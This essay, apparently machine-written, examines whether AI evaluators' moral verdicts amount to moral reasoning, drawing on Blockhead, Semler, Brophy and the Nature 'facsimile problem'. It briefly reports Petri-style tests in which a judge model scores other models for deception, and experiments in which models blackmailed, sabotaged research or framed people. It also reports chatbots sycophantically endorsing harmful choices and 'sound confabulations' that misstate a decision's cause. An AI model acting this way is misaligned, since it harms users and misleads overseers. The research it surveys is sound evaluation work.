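# Whether AI Evaluators' Moral Judgements Count as Moral Reasoning

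## What an AI evaluator does and what is in dispute

An AI evaluator is an AI system used to assess an action, a text, a plan or another AI system. Many assessments concern accuracy or style, but some are moral. In a moral assessment, the evaluator gives a verdict, such as "wrong", "permissible" or a score for honesty, usually with a few sentences of support, called its stated reasons. Most current evaluators of this kind are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether a system that produces a moral verdict is engaged in moral reasoning, and whether people who rely on the verdict need to know whether it is.

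### How people use AI evaluators

Developers use language models to grade the output of other language models, a practice researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) explains that the grading model typically works from criteria or a rubric (a list of points that a good answer should meet). According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), models took over this work because human graders, though they judge well, are expensive and cannot keep up with the volume, but the models' reliability cannot be taken for granted. Some of the grading concerns conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a set of open-source tests called Petri. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario, the model under test acts in it, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.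 Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test how prone models are to sabotaging AI research.

Developers also use evaluators in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used on Claude since 2023, developers write a set of principles and have a model apply them to drafts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original procedure, in which a model responds to a potentially harmful instruction, a separate copy criticises the response using a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises it. In a later phase, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better adheres to a principle. *Living constitutions* (2026) notes that these choices replace human raters' preferences as the feedback for further training.

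The evaluating step can greatly affect how the finished model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's written constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it. The researchers then tested models trained on this material in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Leaving out the review and rewriting raised the rate of misconduct from 1% to 19%.

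Ordinary users mostly encounter evaluators as advisers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 38,000 of some 639,000 conversations, or 6%, as requests for guidance on what users should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics, and a minor one, since health, career, relationships and money made up three-quarters of the total. But a moral question, such as what to tell a dying parent, could be classified under "relationships" or "health". In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public records of use and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated models as authorities on subjective personal matters, relying on them for normative judgements as well as decisions.

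### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a network of simple numerical units, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token; the system appends a probable one and runs the network again on the lengthened text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers first train the network to predict the next token in a body of writing that often runs to trillions of words. They then train it on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. In a further stage, the most advanced models learn to generate a "reasoning trace", which is working that comes before the answer.

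An AI evaluator produces a moral verdict the same way it produces any other text. It outputs the word "wrong" because the network gave that word a high probability based on the preceding text, and it generates its stated reasons token by token in the same way. If the reasons come before the verdict, the network uses them in computing the verdict, and if they come after, it computes them from text that already contains the verdict. Neither order guarantees that the stated reasons report what produced the verdict. Researchers call the degree to which they do "faithfulness".

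### The care-home case

In an invented case, a hospital writes to a care home that one of its residents, a clear-minded man of 84, has a cancer that will probably kill him within two years. His daughter asks the manager not to tell him, because he had a long depression after his wife died and she fears the news would bring on another. The manager agrees, and when the resident asks about his test results, she tells him there is nothing to worry about. Someone describes this to an AI evaluator and asks whether the manager acted wrongly.

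A current model might well answer along these lines. The manager acted wrongly, though out of kindness. The resident can understand his condition, so he, not his daughter, had the authority to decide whether to hear the diagnosis. He asked a direct question and got a false answer. If he doesn't know the truth, he may also lose a say in his treatment and the time to settle his affairs. The daughter's fear deserves weight, given his history. It is a reason to break the news gently and with support at hand, but it does not justify deceiving him. The manager should have found out how much he wanted to know. If he had told her earlier that he never wanted to hear bad news of this kind, the verdict might have been different.

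Is that moral reasoning? Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, say that moral reasoning includes four abilities, and the care-home answer at least has the look of all of them:

- identifying the morally relevant facts, such as the man's clear mind and his direct question, and passing over the drawer;
- converting those facts into moral considerations, so that his clear mind becomes a ground for leaving the decision to him;
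- weighing considerations that conflict, with or without the help of general principles;
- issuing a reasonable recommendation that coheres with the weighing.

This definition is based on what a reasoner can do, so it can be tested, and Zhu and Lazar's tests led them to an optimistic view of current models. They also say their results leave open whether the models' judgements arise for the right sort of reasons. Someone who thinks moral reasoning takes more than the four abilities, perhaps a grasp of why the facts support the conclusion or some concern for the old man, can accept that the evaluator has all four and still deny that it reasons morally.

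### Three questions about one answer

People who argue about an answer like this one often conflate three questions: whether the evaluation is good, whether the evaluator reached it by reasoning, and whether the evaluator is a moral agent. A reader who knows the case can argue about the first from the text alone. The second depends on what happened inside the system, and the text is only indirect evidence of that. The third concerns what kind of thing the evaluator is in general.

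A good evaluation can come from something that does no reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of every possible exchange and printing the matching reply. Blockhead could print the care-home answer word for word, and the answer would be just as good even though the machine had weighed nothing. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The thought experiment therefore leaves open how a real model arrived at its verdict, and shows only that we cannot tell from the quality of a single answer.

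Researchers distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Performance, especially good answers to many unfamiliar cases, is evidence of competence, though later findings can overturn that inference, for instance if a trivial rewording of a case reverses the verdict. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its researcher Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in a *Nature* paper that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. They want that evidence before anyone lets a model decide, say, how to allocate organ transplants.

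Reasoning does not ensure a good evaluation. A doctor of an older school might assume that families know best what the old can bear, think the case through carefully, and conclude that the manager did right. Most medical ethicists today would call that a bad verdict, even though it was reasoned. The appearance of reasoning does not ensure a good evaluation either. Stanford University (2026) reported a study in *Science* in which chatbots, asked for advice on interpersonal dilemmas, often affirmed the user's choices even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. If the daughter had asked such a chatbot, it might have told her in equally fluent prose that she had asked for the right thing.

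Moral agency is a further question. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which roughly means an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. Other philosophers tie the term to having obligations, being open to praise and blame, or handling moral matters competently, and Semler notes that at least some of these can occur without the others. An evaluator might apply all four of Zhu and Lazar's abilities to the manager's conduct and still not meet Semler's definition, because assessing someone else's conduct is different from governing one's own.

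In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar draw this line between the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons and the ability to behave accordingly. They judge that current models are far better at understanding than at behaving. They also say that they make no claim about a model's moral status or guilt when they apply moral terms to it, and that any blame for its failures belongs to the user or the developer. The care-home manager shows that being a moral agent guarantees neither right action nor moral reasoning. She is a moral agent by any of these definitions, but she acted wrongly if the verdict above is right, and she may have said yes to the daughter without thinking about it.

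### Two kinds of consciousness

Sceptics often say that AI systems cannot be moral agents because they lack consciousness. The word has two senses in this debate. An entity is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in its states, as there is when a person feels pain. A state is access conscious if its contents are available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. Philosophers distinguish the two with the idea of a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. A zombie manager would hear the daughter's plea, remember it and act on it without feeling any pity. Semler thinks moral agency clearly requires access consciousness and disputes only the claim that it requires phenomenal consciousness.

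Millière and Buckner find an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be phenomenally conscious, but they also cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. These opinions matter to anyone who holds that an entity must feel something to make a moral judgement, but they have no bearing on whether the care-home answer is a good one.

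### Moral significance and moral content

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks separates judgements that are merely morally significant from judgements with moral content, which are about what is right or good. Some US states and counties use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a person would reoffend if given bail or parole. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) cites it as an example of the risks of leaving important decisions to AI, because it turned out to be biased against Black Americans. Its score is morally significant because it can affect whether someone goes free, but it is a prediction, not a claim about right or wrong. A model's estimate that the resident had a 40% risk of another depression would also be morally significant without having moral content, whereas "The manager acted wrongly" has moral content.

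Much of what evaluators do falls between the two. Ouwerx and colleagues proposed evaluator models that score an answer from 0 to 1 for its fit with a moral theory such as utilitarianism, then combine the scores according to how much confidence the designers place in each theory. Sparks holds that a system that treated every moral question as a question of fit with a theory would not be making moral judgements, because one can always ask whether the act that fits the theory is right. The same doubt applies to a model that checks a draft against a written principle, since conformity with a document is a matter of interpretation. But if the principle is to choose the less harmful of two responses, the model must still decide what counts as harm, which is most of the moral question in the care-home case.

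### Four positions

On the output view, we need to know only how good the evaluation is, not what produced it. Defenders of the process view also require the evaluator to be sensitive to moral reasons in the right way, which they think is possible without consciousness. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, interviewed for IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, denies that language models engage in moral reasoning and says that they generate their outputs by predicting the most plausible continuation of a prompt. Some critics who share his conclusion hold that this kind of computation is not reasoning at all. Others are willing to grant that a computer can reason, but object that reasoning without feeling, motivation or a life at stake is not moral.

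## The view that the output is what matters

The basic case for the output view is that a reader can check the care-home answer without knowing what wrote it. The claim that a clear-minded man should decide for himself whether to hear his diagnosis is equally strong whether it comes from a chatbot or a professor of ethics. People assess one another's advice in much the same way, by listening to it, since nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons. What happens to the resident also depends on the advice. If the manager follows it, the resident learns the truth, even if the evaluator understood nothing.

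This view has a strong and a weak version. On the strong thesis, moral reasoning consists in reliably producing good moral evaluations, so any system that reliably produces them reasons morally. On the weak thesis, whether the system reasons may be a fair question, and the answer may be no, but for many purposes the question doesn't need to be answered. A hospital ethics committee that uses an evaluator to catch considerations its members have overlooked could accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one.

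### From Turing's game to the Moral Turing Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail. In a BBC discussion two years later, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was near enough for his purposes. Rapaport (2026) concludes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing was describing how people would come to judge machines, not defining intelligence. On that reading, Turing did not hold even the general form of the strong thesis.

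The game is harder than it sounds, because the judge can ask follow-up questions. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether a student has understood something or learnt it by rote. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Someone examining the care-home answer could ask why the daughter's wishes don't settle the matter, or what would change if her father had dementia.

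In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to morality. People who disagree about ethical theory can still run it, because it compares the machine with a human rather than with a theory. But the three worried that the test rewards talking well about morality rather than acting well, and that a machine might be identifiable because it was better than a human. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whether the machine is less moral than the human, but worried that this might set the bar too low, given how people behave. A later experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), lends some support to their concern about better machines. Participants picked out the computer's moral evaluations more often than chance,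 possibly because those evaluations seemed superior.

Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that morality is mainly about actions and that how well someone converses about them does not matter. A fluent psychopath could pass the test. That is a serious objection to using the test to find moral agents, but it has less force against an AI evaluator, whose whole job is to assess conduct in words. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) and, after the philosopher Diane Proudfoot responded, published *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

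### Mind-less morality

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, dispense with the human judge. They start from what they call a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to look at when describing a system. An engineer might describe a hospital's pharmacy robot by its voltages and motor positions, and a pharmacist by the prescriptions that go in and the doses that come out. A system is an agent, at a given level, if it has three properties there:

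- interactivity, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether an AI evaluator qualifies therefore depends on how it is described. A bare language model does nothing until someone sends it text, so an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs will find interactivity but no autonomy. If a company runs the same model inside a program that reviews transcripts every night, an observer who cannot see the program's timer will find autonomy as well. Adaptability varies in the same way. The strengths of the model's connections stay fixed during a conversation, but someone who watches only the conversation may see it handle cases differently after a correction.

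Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is a maximum safe dose, one overdose in a million doses makes the pharmacy robot evil. Calling the robot evil does not mean blaming it, because Floridi and Sanders separate being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it. Their "mind-less morality" covers agents "not necessarily exhibiting free will, mental states or responsibility", including animals and organisations.

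This is a bold claim about moral agency, but it does little to support the strong thesis. A pharmacy robot that never exceeds the dose is morally good by this standard, though it has never considered a reason for anything. Someone else chose the threshold and did whatever moral thinking went into it. Semler's definition of a moral agent is much more demanding, because it requires acting from moral reasons. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both the three criteria and the attempt to derive moral agency from a choice of level.

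### Ten criteria for a system without understanding

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, brings a similar outlook to language models. His main concern is "whether an AI system's observable behavior reliably approximates human moral action", and he assumes from the start that the models have no moral agency, consciousness or genuine understanding. Earlier proposals for assessing artificial moral agents asked for full transparency and predictable rule-following, which suited programs with hand-written rules. Brophy thinks these demands make no sense for a network with billions of connections, and he replaces them with ten criteria:

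- moral concordance: the system's outputs stay within the range of defensible human responses;
- context sensitivity: it picks up the morally relevant details of a situation and adjusts to them;
- normative integrity: it keeps to a set of values across situations and resists biases in its training data;
- metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge;
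- systemic resilience: it keeps to its standards when someone tries to trick it;
- trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it;
- corrigibility: people can correct or retrain it;
- partial transparency: it gives people useful insight into a decision, even though its inner workings remain opaque;
- functional autonomy: it handles complex moral tasks without constant supervision;
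- moral imagination: it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise flawed norms.

Brophy tries these out on an imaginary driverless bus controlled by a language model. The bus has to tell a playful push between friends from a menacing one between strangers. When its brakes fail, it has to choose between swerving towards five students and swerving towards a woman with a baby. Afterwards it might report that it had identified five people on one side and two on the other, and that its priority was to minimise casualties. Brophy calls such a report a "sound confabulation" if it gives a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification, whether or not it describes what caused the choice.

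He thinks sound confabulations help people trust and debug the system. The claim about debugging seems too generous. Suppose the bus turned away from the students only because its cameras had failed to detect the baby. A justification about numbers would hide that fault from the engineers. It could still show that the choice was defensible, which would matter to a public inquiry.

Most of this is the weak thesis. Brophy accepts a critic's comparison of his system to an actor who portrays virtue without having any, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He argues that requiring real moral understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which companies are deploying anyway, and would leave nobody with a usable standard for it. But in places he leans towards the strong thesis. He redefines moral competence as reliable behaviour, where others mean producing the right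 outputs for the right reasons. He also asks of a system that behaves well and offers good reasons afterwards, "does this suffice for moral justification in practice?" In one sense it does, because a good argument for swerving left is good whoever or whatever produces it, but that doesn't show that the bus swerved left because of the argument.

### Treating the answer critically

Rapaport distinguishes the two theses more sharply. He concedes that language models may not be intelligent, but holds that what intelligence really is matters less "than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent". He compares the Turing Test to a televised cooking competition, where the result depends on the judges' responses, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others love. A "credulous" judge has a friendly chat with a model and treats it as intelligent, while an "incredulous" judge, typically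 an expert, probes it for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks that models have satisfied only the credulous judges. Both kinds of judge respond only to the output, so how the system produces it doesn't affect their decision.

Rapaport worries that most users are credulous. He describes a conversation with Eliza, a program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's remarks back on them as questions. A user pretending to be Hamlet saw the play in a new way when the program happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment, but the insight was the user's own. Similarly, the daughter in the care-home case might find wisdom in an answer mainly because it agreed with her. Rapaport also reports asking Google about the actor David Alan Grier and getting an AI summary that merged him with a professor of the same name. He concludes that treating all output sceptically, whether it comes from people or machines,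 matters more than knowing who or what generated it, or how.

This is a clear statement of the weak thesis, and it is hard to fault for a single answer that someone reads with care. It works less well as general advice, because nobody can check everything, and how carefully to check depends partly on what one believes about the source. Rapaport's own case for caution relies on such beliefs, including his claim that language models work by predicting likely words and have no concern for truth.

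The strong thesis is harder to find in a pure form, but Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) comes close. It concludes that systems able to examine their own earlier decisions "can instantiate degrees of free will and moral reasoning" without consciousness. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas, added personal relationships or social pressure, and checked whether the verdicts changed. Under Porter's criteria, unchanged verdicts would count against the hypothesis and suitable changes would count as responsiveness to reasons. But a model that gave in to pressure would also change its verdict. Calling the change a response to reasons is a claim about its cause, so Porter's argument relies partly on the process view.

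### The machine with every answer

Blockhead, the lookup machine, is the standard counterexample to the strong thesis. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block set out to refute the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party always responds sensibly. After each remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It can respond sensibly for the full hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

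In a moral version, a panel of wise people writes a verdict, with reasons, for every case that anyone could describe in 100 words, and a machine matches each incoming description to its entry. Given the care-home case, it prints the panel's answer. If the description adds that the resident once asked never to hear bad news, it prints the panel's answer to that case instead. The output is as good as the panel's judgement, but the machine only compares strings of letters and doesn't weigh any considerations. If moral reasoning were just reliably producing good evaluations, the machine would be doing it. It plainly isn't, so the strong thesis is false.

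Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000 options for each of the 100 places, which gives

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400

possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But even if only one in 10^200 described an intelligible case, the panel would have 10^200 entries to write, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block gives a larger figure for his own machine. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations.

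He replies that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible". The strong thesis is a claim about what reasoning is, so an imaginary case can refute it as well as a real one. Someone whose definition of life covered paper clips would have to withdraw it, even if nobody had a better one. A defender of the thesis could insist that the machine does reason morally, but would then have to say the same of a large enough book of model answers with a good index.

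Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it does so little with a question. He compares it to a man named Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. But he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no panel to borrow reasoning from. Block does not require a system to work as humans do, and he would call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent. So whether the computation in a language model can amount to reasoning is a separate dispute. The best-known argument that it cannot is John Searle's Chinese Room.

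### Right by chance

An evaluator that tosses a coin and prints "wrong" for heads and "permissible" for tails has an even chance of being right about the care-home manager. Its chance of getting 20 such cases right is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so if a million of these evaluators took the test, we should expect about one perfect score. That evaluator's verdicts would be as correct as anyone's, but it would be foolish to consult it about the next case, because it would still have only an even chance of being right.

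A defender of the strong thesis can answer the coin example more easily than the lookup table. The thesis is about reliable output, and the lucky evaluator is not reliable, because it would have given the opposite verdict if the coin had landed the other way. Block similarly notes that a machine might pass the Turing Test by accident, without being disposed to pass it. But this means that a record of an evaluator's past verdicts is not enough, because we also need to know which verdicts it would give.

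### Success on new cases

The defender can reply that real evaluators face an endless supply of new cases. Someone could change one fact at a time in the care-home case, so that the resident has advanced dementia, or the daughter stands to inherit, or the manager says only that she would like his doctor to explain the results. If the verdicts and stated reasons change appropriately across thousands of such variations, neither luck nor a table of stored answers is a credible explanation. Even training data of roughly 10^13 words covers almost none of the 10^400 possible strings. Something in the system must therefore be picking up the features that matter.

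This is a good argument, and we rely on something like it when we conclude that other people reason. But in this argument, good output is evidence of a process. If moral reasoning were only good output, the defender would not need to infer anything further and would have no grounds for excluding the lookup table. Block responded to a version of this move by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted to count a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The condition is meant to exclude the lookup machine. Block answered that anyone who adds it has conceded that output is not all that matters, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

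Block also doubted that it was the right condition. A computer might predict everything a philosopher would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. This would involve no explosion of search, since the computer would solve the same equations over and over. Block thought it would imitate her philosophy without doing any, though he admitted that he only sketched the argument for this. If he is right, a defender who grants that process matters has to say which processes count, because excluding stored answers will not be enough.

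None of this refutes the weak thesis, but the point about new cases matters to its defenders too. A test covers a limited number of cases, and a good score is a reason to trust the next verdict only if whatever produced the score will keep working. An evaluator that condemns anyone who lies would correctly condemn the care-home manager and do well on a test full of similar cases. But suppose a violent man telephones the care home to ask whether his former wife works there, and the manager lies and says no. The evaluator would condemn her again. A person reading that verdict would probably notice the mistake, but a company that has the evaluator score ten thousand transcripts a day probably wouldn't, so it needs to know in advance what the verdicts depend on.

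## The view that sensitivity to reasons is enough

Defenders of the process view hold that an evaluator's verdict should depend on the facts that make an act right or wrong. An evaluator that condemns the care-home manager should do so because she deceived a clear-minded man about his own illness, and it should not condemn her if he had asked her to keep such news from him. An evaluator that condemned her because the description contained the words "cancer" and "daughter" would reach the right verdict here but would be unreliable in other cases. Unlike many sceptics, defenders of this view don't think the evaluator has to feel anything when it responds to the facts.

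Semler argues that moral agents don't need consciousness, though the argument concerns moral agents in general, not evaluators. Semler imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, with any ability except phenomenal consciousness. Semler considers four capacities that a moral agent must have (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and argues that the robot could have them all. Other philosophers had usually defended weaker claims, for instance that people can act morally without being aware of their reasons at the time. Some also count companies as moral agents, although companies feel nothing. But companies have conscious members, while the robot would contain no consciousness at all.

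### Acting and having moral concepts

On the standard theory of action, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. Neither does an intention to raise an arm, or a desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard. Desire is the hardest case for this argument, because some philosophers explain it in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect and cannot be the desire itself.

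These examples all come from people who feel many other things. They show that a particular belief or desire can lack feeling, but not that a being without any feeling could have beliefs and desires. Semler admits a similar gap when discussing moral understanding.

Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and Semler thinks this may take more than producing the right word in familiar cases. A thinker with concepts can recombine them, so anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. A thinker with moral concepts can probably also tell moral norms from conventions. An evaluator that treated lying to the resident and calling him by his first name as the same sort of offence would not meet that condition.

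Pain is a difficult concept for Semler's robot, because knowing what pain is seems to include knowing how it feels. Semler answers that when we think about other people's pain we use a third-person concept. We know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. The robot could know all of this, and Semler thinks that would be enough for it to work out its obligations.

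### Noticing, recognising and adjusting

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, recognise them as reasons, and adjust its decisions to them.

For Semler, it doesn't matter how an agent notices the morally relevant facts. A person can hear someone cry out in pain, read about it or work out that it must be happening. An evaluator gets everything from text, which can make these facts too easy to notice. If a description calls the resident "clear-minded", the evaluator doesn't have to work out one of the most important facts for itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests rely too heavily on ready-made scenarios of this kind. The test would be harder, and more like real life, if the description mentioned only that the man does his own tax return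 and had corrected the manager about the date.

Noticing a fact is different from treating it as a reason. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He might notice that the short way would hurt someone and still not count this against taking it. An evaluator could similarly list the resident's clear mind among the facts of the case and give it no weight. Conversely, a person may know that pain is a reason not to do something but be bad at reading pain in people's faces.

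Semler uses the term "regulative control" for the ability to adjust. For example, someone dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learnt that one had stolen from the other. Semler argues that an agent can have this control without feeling moved by its reasons. Critics such as the philosopher Carissa Véliz deny this.

### Understanding why the lie was wrong

A person could recognise moral reasons, give each its proper weight and act accordingly, all by following a rulebook, and have no idea why the rules are as they are. Semler therefore adds moral understanding as a separate requirement and explains it with six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009. Hills stated them for any claim and the reason why it is true. Here the claim is that the manager acted wrongly, and the reason is that she deceived a man who could understand his condition and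 had asked about it. Someone who understands why she acted wrongly can:

1. follow another person's explanation, for example a nurse's remark that news about a man's body belongs to him before it belongs to his family;
2. explain the point in their own words, without leaning on the nurse's phrasing;
3. conclude that the manager acted wrongly (or probably did) when they hear only the facts;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a bank clerk who tells a clear-minded widow that her savings are safe, when they are not, because her son wants to spare her the worry;
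5. give the right explanation when they hear only that the manager acted wrongly, and so name the deception and not, say, her failure to consult her own employer;
6. give the right explanation when they hear only that the bank clerk acted wrongly.

A student who had memorised a textbook passage on telling patients the truth could recite an explanation of the manager's mistake. The bank clerk's case would be more likely to reveal the memorisation, because the passage does not cover savings and the student would have to see what the two cases have in common. Semler stresses this use of moral concepts in new situations and argues that none of the six abilities depends on feeling.

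Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow. A night carer might see at once that the lie was wrong but be unable to say why, and it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't understand the situation. Language models raise the opposite worry. They are so good at explaining that a test that gives most of its marks for explanations will tend to favour them over the carer, whoever is the better judge. Sliwa also thinks that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience, though as Semler reads Sliwa, experience is only one of several routes to understanding.

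### A claim about what is possible

Semler argues that a non-conscious moral agent could exist, not that any existing system has these capacities. Semler calls even this claim somewhat speculative, because nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness. A more modest conclusion is that the burden of proof has shifted to those who insist on consciousness. They should explain which capacity requires it and why a small amount of feeling would make the difference.

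*On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis Semler completed in January 2025, argues that the language models of the time lacked mental states on two leading theories of what mental states are, and so could not act intentionally. It also concludes that they had only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this matters more for the judgement about competence than for the argument about mental states, since better answers would not by themselves give beliefs or desires to a system that had none. May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper on moral competence, said in April 2026 that current systems were not morally competent but that future ones might be. Zhu and Lazar are more hopeful, and think that several recent papers have overstated the evidence against the models.

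An AI evaluator may not need everything Semler requires of the robot, because it only assesses what someone else did. It needs no desire or intention to help the resident. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents whom we can also hold responsible, and an evaluator might be neither kind of agent and still judge the manager well. It does need moral concepts, the ability to notice and weigh reasons and adjust its verdicts to them, and enough understanding to handle cases its developers did not foresee.

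The point about mental states is harder to dismiss. If a system has no beliefs, it is unclear how it could take the man's clear mind as a reason for anything. A defender of the process view could answer that the system only needs an internal state that carries this information and affects the verdict in the right way, whether or not philosophers call that state a belief. This would lower the standard for an evaluator, but would still require more than good output.

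### Moral competence and its facsimile

The *Nature* paper, published in February 2026, sets out a plan for testing whether language models have this sort of sensitivity. The philosopher Julia Haas led the work, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) says that Haas's team took the contrast between performance and competence from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion. We often explain people's performance by their competence, but that explanation fails for a pupil who gets full marks by copying from a neighbour. OKDiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news article on the *Nature* paper, compares language models to such a pupil.

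Haas and her colleagues call this the "facsimile problem". As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as imitation without stable underlying commitments. These are different worries, because a model could hold the same values every time but apply them by matching words, while another could weigh the facts sensibly but start from different values each time.

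Ordinary test questions are a poor way to detect a facsimile. According to May (UAB Reporter, 2026), language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral questions that experts wrote for humans and the commentary on the answers. The team therefore recommends adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases to try to show that a model is not competent. In their best-known example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would then be raising his own half-brother. This resembles incest on the surface, but it involves no sex between relatives, and the moral considerations are different. A model that condemns it as incest may be responding to words that usually accompany a taboo.

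*Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a university class, gives two versions of the example. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. An evaluator that gives both the same verdict has missed something important. But the versions differ in whether they involve sex, secrecy and consent, so an evaluator that tells them apart might be relying on only one of these. A tester would have to change each separately to find out which.

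Haas's team also points out that most moral decisions involve many considerations. Even choosing a dish in a restaurant can involve animal welfare, price, health, family custom and whether one plans to share the food. Whether one consideration counts can depend on the others. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Other details, such as whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday, make no difference. The team therefore wants tests in which testers can add or remove a range of details, some morally relevant and some not. It also wants testers to vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

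A last problem is that moral views differ between cultures and professions, and no test can remove the disagreement. OKDiario reports two suggestions from the paper. A model could present the range of answers that a given community would find reasonable, or it could change its moral framework when a user specifies a context. This is an unusual idea of competence, because we normally call people competent when they hold well-argued views that fit their own values. But it need not conflict with sensitivity to reasons, since a lawyer who can advise under both French and English law has to notice which facts matter under each. It does make the care-home case harder to mark, because where custom gives families a say in whether a patient hears a diagnosis, some people would accept the manager's silence, though perhaps not her lie.

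### A test with forty pairs

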